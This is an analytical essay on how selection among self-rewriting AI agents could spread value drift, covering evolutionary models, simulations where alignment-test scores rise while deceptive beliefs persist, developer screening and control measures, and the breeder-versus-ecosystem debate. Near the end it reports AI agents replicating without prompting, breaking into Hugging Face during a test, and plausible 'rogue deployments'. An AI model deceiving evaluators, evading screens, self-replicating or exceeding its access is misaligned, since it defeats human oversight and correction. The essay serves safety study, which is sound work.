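By generation 50,000, five of the seven mutator strains grew more slowly than their ancestor on almost every alternative nutrient. The strains without mutator genes still had more gains than losses. Leiby and Marx conclude that most of the losses came from accumulated neutral mutations. If adapting to glucose had required the losses, both groups should have shown them.

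A second test supports this. Random mutations tend to make proteins less stable, and unstable proteins work better at lower temperatures. When Leiby and Marx cooled the cultures from 37°C to 30°C, the 50,000-generation mutators improved relative to their ancestor in 98 cases and got worse in 37. The non-mutators improved in 56 and got worse in 57. Neither test can identify the cause of any single loss. That would require putting individual mutations into otherwise unchanged bacteria.

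The losses took a long time to appear. At generation 20,000, even the mutators had more gains than losses, because some mutations that helped on glucose also helped on other nutrients. A safety test early in an agent's lineage could be similarly reassuring and still be a poor guide to later generations.

One of the two mutator strains that escaped the general decline feeds on material from dead cells. Leiby and Marx suggest that this diet kept a wider range of its abilities in use. By analogy, selection would protect the values that regularly affect how often an agent gets copied, and the rest would drift.

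### Harris's tree of designs

The guard–rewriter model assumes a steady supply of improvements. Harris asks what happens in the long run, when the supply may run out. He models programs as an infinite tree that starts from one original program. Each program branches into the successors it might design, each with its own probability, and no program appears twice. Humans control a program's fitness, which is the computing resource its descendants receive, but not what the program designs.

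Fitness need not increase in this model. In the simplest tree, every program designs exactly one successor. If each successor is less fit than its parent, the population's fitness declines because there are no alternatives to select.

A lineage's long-run success depends on its *lineage exponent*, its average growth factor per generation. If Z(s) is the size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit, then

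g = limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s increases

For example, a lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2. A lineage with a constant fitness of 2.1 will eventually outgrow it, even though the first lineage's fitness averages 2.5. A program's exponent is never lower than a descendant's, because the descendant's lineage is part of its own. The exponent can therefore only stay the same or fall along a line of descent. When all the exponents exist, the only branches that last are those that keep the original program's exponent.

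### Why locked copies win if improvement has a limit

Harris then adds a condition called *η-locking*, under which every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. If no reachable program has a fitness above some limit f\*, locked copies take over the population and average fitness approaches f\*.

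The proof compares the growth of an elite with that of the rest of the population. The elite consists of the locked programs with fitness above a threshold a, set just below f\*. Elite programs produce only elite programs, and some of their lineages grow by a factor greater than a in every generation. The rest of the population grows by a factor of at most a. Programs with fitness of a or less can't grow faster than that. Unlocked programs with higher fitness could grow by as much as f\*, but at least a fraction η of their offspring join the elite, which leaves a factor of at most (1 − η)f\*. This is less than a if the threshold is close enough to f\*. For example, if f\* = 10, η = 0.1 and a = 9.5, it is at most 9. The elite therefore outgrows the rest, and since the threshold can be arbitrarily close to f\*, average fitness must approach f\*.

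In one of Harris's examples, the programs on a main line have fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. A fraction η of each program's offspring enter a locked lineage, and the rest become the next program on the main line. With η = 0.1, locked copies make up 10% of the population after one generation, 51% after ten and 97% after 50.

Guards win as a group in this example, but each guard eventually loses to one that locked itself later, at a higher fitness. After ten generations, the most common locked copies are of the sixth program, and after 50 they are of the 17th.

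The late guards also inherit more value drift. In the guard–rewriter example, suppose improvements run out after 1,000 rounds. A lineage that made ten rewrites every round would have gone through about 200 value changes, compared with about 20 for a lineage of guards. If the rewriters' descendants then lock themselves and take over, they preserve the values that resulted from all 200 changes.

Part of the locked copies' success follows from the definition of locking. Unlocked programs keep producing locked ones, but never the reverse. Even if every program had the same fitness, the unlocked share would be multiplied by 1 − η each generation. With η at 1%, it would fall to 37% of its starting value after 100 generations. In the Price equation, this is change through transmission. In practice, developers can unlock an agent by restoring its permission to edit itself. If locked agents were unlocked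 at the same rate as unlocked agents locked themselves, and fitness were equal, the population would settle at half locked and half unlocked.

### When there is always a better design

If fitness has no upper limit, locked copies may never take over. Harris gives an example in which each program on the main line is so much fitter than the last that its offspring outnumber everything produced before. A fraction η of these offspring are locked copies, a small fraction ε continue the main line, and the rest don't work. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, about 10% of the population is locked at any time, 1% is the next design and 89% doesn't work. Average fitness still reaches ever higher values because the few working programs are so successful.

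Locked copies never disappear in this case, because every generation produces new ones. But nearly all of these copies come from the latest design, and the next design soon outnumbers them. Agents that locked themselves early, with their original values intact, would shrink toward zero as a share of the population.

Which case applies to AI agents depends on more than whether capability has a ceiling. Harris gives each program a fixed fitness, but developers copy a real agent more or less often depending on its rivals and the work available. A new kind of task, or a better language model to build on, could make new improvements possible after the old ones had run out. Locked agents couldn't use them, so any remaining rewriters would regain the advantage.

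Harris also notes that the tree rules out merging code and reusing parts of earlier systems. This makes the contest harder for guards than it might be in practice, because they can't adopt improvements that rewriters have already found.

### Locking only the values

Harris's lock freezes the whole program, so a locked agent keeps its values only by giving up all further improvement. An agent that locked only its values could keep rewriting the rest of itself. In the guard–rewriter model, its values wouldn't drift, and it would lose only the improvements that require changing them.

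Suppose these make up a fifth of all improvements. A value-locked agent that makes ten rewrites per round then finds improvements as often as an unrestricted agent that makes eight. If it competes against equal numbers of unrestricted agents that also make ten, and improvements arrive one at a time, the value-locked type produces the next sweep 44% of the time (8 out of 18). A guard that made only one rewrite per round would win 9% of the time against the same rivals. Under clonal interference, if a takeover needs four further improvements, a rare value-locked agent would have 0.8⁴, or 41%, of an unrestricted rewriter's chance of taking over.

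So locking its values puts an agent at much less of a disadvantage than giving up rewriting, if it can do the first without the second. The experiments on protected safety instructions suggest that the disadvantage from locking is sometimes close to zero and sometimes larger. The calculation also assumes that the lock covers everything that affects the agent's values, which would be hard to confirm for values that depend on the model's weights.

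Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study a still narrower lock, a prohibition on one kind of action. In their model, each generation rewards either completing a task or following a rule of conduct. The same action is rewarded for every copy of an agent, and only copies that took it reproduce. If the task is rewarded in 80% of generations, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule. A lineage that always does the task dies out the first time following the rule is rewarded.

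The careful lineage can lose most of its share before conduct starts to matter. In a training environment that rewards only task performance, it grows 80% as fast as its rival, so its share falls from half the population to below 10% in ten generations. Whether it survives long enough to benefit from its caution depends on how soon conduct starts to matter.

Brennan and colleagues also compare prohibitions with conduct that agents learn from experience. Later training that rewards only the task can undo learned conduct, and the time this takes is proportional to the agent's experience of environments that rewarded conduct. Learned conduct is easier to undo in an agent with limited memory. Later experience can't undo a prohibition, even a mistaken one. Brennan and colleagues think the case for a prohibition is strongest where a single violation could end a deployment.

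### When copying depends on a test

Values may also affect copying through the tests developers use to choose agents. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) gives each simulated AI model a set of beliefs. Each belief has a test signal (its effect on the model's score in an alignment test) and a true value (its effect on the world). Models with higher scores leave more copies. A belief's true value influences copying only through its correlation, ρ, with the test signal. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it has a positive test signal and a negative true value.

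In the simplest version, models copy their beliefs without mutation. The final test score was between 0.39 and 0.43 at every value of ρ. When ρ was 0, 35% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, compared with an expected 25% at the start, and the average true value at the end was −0.03. When ρ was 1, no beliefs were deceptive at the end, and the average true value was 0.40. The score alone was therefore almost no help in telling these populations apart.

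Later versions draw beliefs from separate benign, neutral and deceptive groups and let child models swap some beliefs for new ones. Under the strongest selection, this mutation raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96, but true value didn't improve with it. With mutation, true value averaged −0.058 under the weakest selection and −0.083 under the strongest.

Eicher also simulated test questions that activate related beliefs together. This made little difference alone, but with mutation it raised the score to 0.99. Eicher attributes this to a form of hitchhiking, in which beliefs with a poor signal survive because the test credits them with the good signal of related ones. The higher score is compatible with this explanation, but establishing it would require following the hitchhiking beliefs themselves.

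The three models differ in ways that limit what each can say about the contest.

| Model | What differs between agents | Do copies inherit a rewrite rate? | How values affect copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and rewriters | Rewrite rate | Yes | They don't |
| Harris | The whole design | Only as complete locking | Through the fitness that humans assign |
| Eicher | Beliefs | No, all models in a run share one rate | Through the test |

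All models within each run of Eicher's simulation have the same mutation rate, so the simulation can't show frequent rewriters spreading. It supports the narrower point that more variation can improve what a test measures without improving what the test misses.

Eicher's best result also involved mutation, combined with test questions that adapted to common deceptive beliefs and an evaluator that got better at recognising true value. Compared with the baseline, true value rose by 0.12 and the share of deceptive beliefs fell by about 9 percentage points, with no significant change in test score. The improving evaluator alone reduced deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points but also lowered the test score. Adaptive questions alone reduced true value. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear how much mutation contributed.

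Deception can also directly increase the number of copies a program gets. Harris considers programs whose fitness is the sum of two contributions, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving human evaluators, which evolve independently. With locking and a limit on fitness, both contributions rise to their maximum. For example, if capability can contribute at most 8 and deception at most 2, average fitness approaches 10, which requires maximising both. The locked copies that take over would then be as deceptive as any program the tree can produce.

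Selection can also favour the original values, if they produce more copies in practice than the evaluator's target does. Lo and Zhao model a lineage that improves itself quickly towards a wrong target, alongside one that keeps the behaviour that actually works best. The first lineage keeps improving by its own evaluator's standard, but the second eventually outgrows it. Searching more widely only gets the first lineage to the wrong target sooner.

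This correction can take a very long time. Suppose an action succeeds 60% of the time, so a lineage grows fastest when 60% of its members take that action, and the evaluator's target is 55%. By Lo and Zhao's formula, a lineage that stays at 60% grows only about 0.5% faster per generation than one at 55%. If it starts as one agent in 10,000, it needs about 1,800 generations to reach half the population. With a target of 40%, the difference in growth is larger and the same recovery takes about 110 generations. If the difference in values doesn't affect copying, as in the guard–rewriter model, the guards have no such advantage and selection never corrects the drift.

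## Does human control over copying prevent the effect?

Human control prevents the effect only if people consider the changes an agent has made to itself when they decide whether to copy it. If they copy whichever agents perform best, a high rewrite rate can spread much as it would without human control. Most of the published dispute about evolution in AI concerns whether selection will make AI systems selfish. Some of its arguments lead to different conclusions when applied to an agent's readiness to rewrite itself.

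### Bred or naturally selected?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that competition between companies, and between states, will determine which traits AI agents have, whatever their designers intend. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will tend to do better. This is direct selection, because the weaker constraint itself gives the agent an advantage. Hendrycks comes closest to describing hitchhiking in a scenario he labels hypothetical, where the systems that their programmers constrain least improve fastest and drift furthest from their intended nature. No model or measurement supports that link. In the same scenario, companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones. This would spread a readiness to self-modify only if the companies copied whole agents.

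In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that AI systems resemble domestic animals. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not breeding them. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich don't equate "domesticated" with "safe", since an army could breed AI for lethality. They also agree that AI systems reproducing without supervision would be a grave danger.

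The argument from breeders' intentions does little to rule out hitchhiking, because breeders also get traits they never chose. One of the argument's own examples is the potato, which breeding sometimes made poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene. A developer who breeds agents for coding skill may likewise get agents that often rewrite themselves, without wanting them.

Boudry and Friederich's argument about sharing is a much stronger objection. Companies borrow from one another, so improvements to AI move between lineages, and natural selection then "loses traction", they say. This sharing weakens the linkage between the rewrite rate and the capability gains it produces, just as recombination weakens linkage in microbes. Boudry and Friederich also expect AI to change more through large redesigns than through small variations, and a redesign may not preserve its predecessor's habits.

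They add that an AI system improving itself would plan its own evolution, so selection would not be blind. But foresight about performance alone would help rewriting spread, because an agent that makes fewer failed edits loses less performance to them. Foresight would work against the spread only if the agent also predicted how edits would change its values.

### Many breeders

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its abstract distinguishes "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. The paper proposes restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and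 changing selection pressures so that they work against deception and loss of control.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that anyone centrally controls the breeding of AI models. Users, hobbyists and competitors can cheaply copy and modify a model once its developers publish the weights. A company may select for docility, but a platform that adopts its model may select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters.

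Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Thousands of people with different aims produced medieval crops and dog breeds, and Boudry argues that varied aims make AI systems less likely to all converge on one type, such as a selfish one. The reply works well for selfishness but less well for self-rewriting, because breeders who want different things may all benefit from lineages that adapt quickly. If one company wants persuasive agents and another wants cheap programming agents, agents that often rewrite themselves could spread in both companies' populations. This is an inference from the theory of evolvability, and nobody has tested it on agents bred for different purposes.

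The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-editing coding agents described earlier. *Evolvable AI* treats it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry seems right that people chose the coding benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. But hitchhiking can happen in a breeder scenario too. It requires only that the score favours the gains that rewriting produces and doesn't penalise the rewriting itself. Both benchmarks meet these conditions.

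### Copying the best performers

An invented example shows how quickly this could happen. A developer has 100 agents, ten rewriters and 90 guards. In each round, a rewriter has a 10% chance of finding an improvement and a guard has a 1% chance. The developer selects only for performance, keeping the agents that improved and refilling the population with equal numbers of copies of each. On average, one rewriter and 0.9 guards improve in the first round, so rewriters make up about 53% of the next population. After a second round they make up about 92%.

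In a population this small, the rewriters can disappear by chance. This happens in the first round about one time in five, when at least one guard improves and no rewriter does. The example also assumes that agents inherit their rewrite rate and that the developer copies them whole. If both hold, strict breeding speeds up hitchhiking, because copies of an agent that finds a single improvement can replace every agent that found none.

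Breeding for performance doesn't always preserve the source of variation, however. In one of Hintze's experiments, a program followed a single lineage of tiny language models and continued at each step from a high-scoring offspring. The score came from a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Each model carried code for varying its strategy in the game. At step 97, a mutation damaged this code so that it could no longer produce three of the 12 symbols that made up a strategy, yet the lineage reached a perfect score ten steps later. An earlier mutation had doubled the resources needed to make some copies. Selection on the score alone didn't remove either mutation. The lineage had no rival with a different mutation rate, so the experiment can't show which rate would have won.

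### Screening for values

Developers can also test agents' values and delete the agents whose values have changed. A rewrite that changes values then leaves its lineage with fewer copies, so it adds to the load.

The following example is also invented. Between one widely copied improvement and the next, a guard's lineage makes an average of 0.5 value-changing rewrites. A rewriter makes ten times as many rewrites of every kind, so its lineage makes 5 value-changing ones, or 4.5 more than the guard's. Let c be the share of value changes that the developers catch. If improvements arrive at regular intervals, a rewriter is more likely than a guard to produce the next takeover by a factor of about

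10 × e^(−4.5c)

If the developers catch every change, this is 10 × e^(−4.5), or 0.11, and rewriters lose. If they catch a tenth of them, it is 10 × e^(−0.45), or 6.4, and rewriters spread. Rewriters break even when the developers catch about 51% of changes.

Selection can still favour a smaller increase in rewriting when a tenfold increase fails. As shown earlier, when improvements compete, selection stops raising the rate once a lineage makes about one harmful rewrite per improvement. Here the harmful rewrites are the value changes that developers catch. If developers catch a fraction c of all value changes, the lineage makes about 1/c value changes for each improvement, and developers miss about (1 − c)/c for each improvement.

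| Value changes caught | Advantage of a tenfold rewriter | Stable rewrite rate, compared with guards | Unnoticed value changes per improvement at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 20 times | 9 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 4 times | 1 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 2.2 times | 0.11 |
| 100% | 0.11 | 2 times | 0 |

With a weak screen, the rate of rewriting can therefore rise 20-fold, and each improvement then comes with nine unnoticed value changes, compared with 0.45 at the guards' original rate. With a perfect screen, the rate can still double, but no changed values survive. The table leaves out other harmful rewrites, which would lower the stable rates.

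The result also depends on how regularly improvements arrive. If they arrive one at a time and at random, some come early enough for a rewriter to take over before screening has removed much of its lineage. A perfect screen then gives 10 / (1 + 4.5), or about 1.8, so even tenfold rewriters spread, though with their values intact.

Developers may prefer to undo a bad edit and keep the agent that made it. This protects against the changes they catch as well as deletion does, but it barely selects against rewriters, which lose only the edit and stay in the population. If developers catch and undo 90% of changes, a tenfold rewriter keeps nearly all of its advantage and accumulates 0.5 unnoticed value changes per improvement, compared with 0.05 for a guard. Undoing edits therefore makes each rewrite safer, but selection can still increase the number of rewrites.

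Developers could use their control most directly by selecting against high rewrite rates. They can count edits far more easily than they can measure values, and they can refuse to copy agents that exceed a limit, or they can prevent agents from editing themselves at all. They would lose any improvements that the extra rewriting would have produced.

### What testing can miss

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's essay as a commentary, together with a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because as AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures harder to find. They add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the danger worse.

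In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers will probably have to judge AI by its behaviour and that this carries some risk. But breeders selected dogs by behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics.

A screen is less likely to catch changed values the more rarely they show. Suppose an agent with changed values misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, and developers run 200 independent tests. They have an 18% chance of seeing the problem. In the example above, a catch rate of 18% leaves tenfold rewriters with an advantage of 4.4. Reaching the break-even point would take about 720 tests for each agent. Yet an agent with changed values that went on to handle a million tasks would misbehave about 1,000 times.

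Screening lets through the changes it fails to detect. If some lineages tend to produce changes that are harder to detect, those lineages leave more copies. *Evolvable AI* compares this with antibiotic resistance, since any control that is not completely effective selects for ways around it. Boudry replies that AI companies already respond to apparent deception by retraining their models, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time. Such retraining does select against visible drift. Better scores are weaker evidence, because the test score in Eicher's simulation could rise without any improvement in true value.

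Rana and Singh propose rules that would make agents easier to delete. Developers would sign each variant of an agent so they could later revoke it, log its high-risk tool calls independently, and test in advance whether it still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. These rules put rewriters at a disadvantage only if someone revokes agents because their values have changed. A cap on the number of copies would restrict both guards and rewriters, so it would do less to change which of them spreads.

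The sides also disagree about who has to prove their case. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious harm. Boudry objects that this principle has led governments to reject useful technologies, such as nuclear power, whose absence also caused deaths. The objection has less force against recording how often agents edit themselves, which costs little and doesn't stop anyone from using the agents.

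### Do developers that allow more rewriting win?

A developer that screens carefully may lose customers to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make a technology safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the company's bankruptcy. If customers punished value drift similarly, the market would add to the load on rewriters. But a customer may never notice a slight shift in an agent's values, whereas passengers hear about a crash and know which airline to blame. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it is opaque and has a wide range of uses.

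Competition could raise rewrite rates without selection between developers. If every company doubled its agents' rewrite rate because a rival had done so, the average would double while each company's share of the copies in use stayed the same. If the Price equation were applied to companies, all of this change would be in the transmission term. Selection requires that companies whose agents rewrite more also gain a larger share of the copies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the incentive not to slow down, which can exist with or without such selection.

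Some developers seem to be speeding up more than others. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8; Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

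These figures don't show selection for rewriting. The companies used different measures, and two companies are too few to establish a relationship. AI can also speed up research without any agent editing itself, for example by writing code for experiments that people design. More detail about how AI contributed might help, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

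Developers grow at different rates, as selection requires. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold per year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and one grew tenfold while the other grew 3.5-fold, the faster one would have 74% of their combined revenue a year later. Any trait its agents happened to have would become more common as its share grew. However, nothing in the revenue figures links the faster growth to rewriting, and many other differences between the companies could explain it.

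Developers have also chosen to slow down. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The announcement shows that a leading company has some freedom to hold back despite competition, but an effect this small is little evidence of whether a longer pause would hurt the company commercially. The 14-day wait would lengthen the time between generations of models without changing which agents the company copies.

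Restraint would put a developer at less of a competitive disadvantage if every developer had to slow down. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, likewise told Fortune (2026) that pacing had to be predictable and verifiable across the frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Such pacing limits capability but does not change the rewrite rate, so rewriters could still displace guards within each company. Developers would have more time to test each generation, but this helps only if they use it to look for changed values.

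Control also depends on developers noticing what is happening in their own companies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Copying outside developers' control

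In the ecosystem scenario, agents copy themselves onto computers without permission and compete for computing power. Nobody has reported a population of AI agents that survives and evolves this way, but agents have shown some of the abilities it would require. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and others in which they did so by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, which led OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios.

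Starting such a population is easier than getting it to evolve. Copying a model's weights exactly produces no variation, and Hintze found that the other ways of reproducing a model took a lot of computation or were unstable. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters took about two days on a rented H200 processor to train a child from its own output, and the child recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over chance on a set of benchmarks. When much smaller models copied and mutated their own weights, many populations accumulated harmful mutations and died out.

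Twelve of the populations with the highest mutation rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, nearly every working model had turned the instruction that mutates its weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. The models then copied themselves exactly and left no broken offspring. When Hintze gave no credit for exact copies, all 80 further populations died out. This was still a breeder scenario, because Hintze chose parents by their score in the same block-catching game. But escaped models that mutated their own weights would probably leave broken offspring too, so selection could also favour exact copying among them.

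An escaped agent could avoid these drawbacks by keeping its weights fixed and changing only its prompts, notes and tools. Selection might then directly favor a higher rewrite rate, because defenders would keep finding ways to detect the agent and could easily block a lineage that never changed. Boudry notes that some computer viruses already alter their own code to evade antivirus software, and that decades of this contest have not produced a catastrophe. These viruses benefit from the change itself, so their success isn't an example of hitchhiking.

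Agents in the wild might also take useful code from unrelated lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other species. Taking code this way would help the agents adapt, but it would weaken hitchhiking, as sharing between companies would.

Boudry agrees with *Evolvable AI* that nobody should release self-replicating agents, and supports a ban. Rana and Singh would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. Such rules would help keep copying under developers' control, but the spread of self-modification would still depend on what developers select for.
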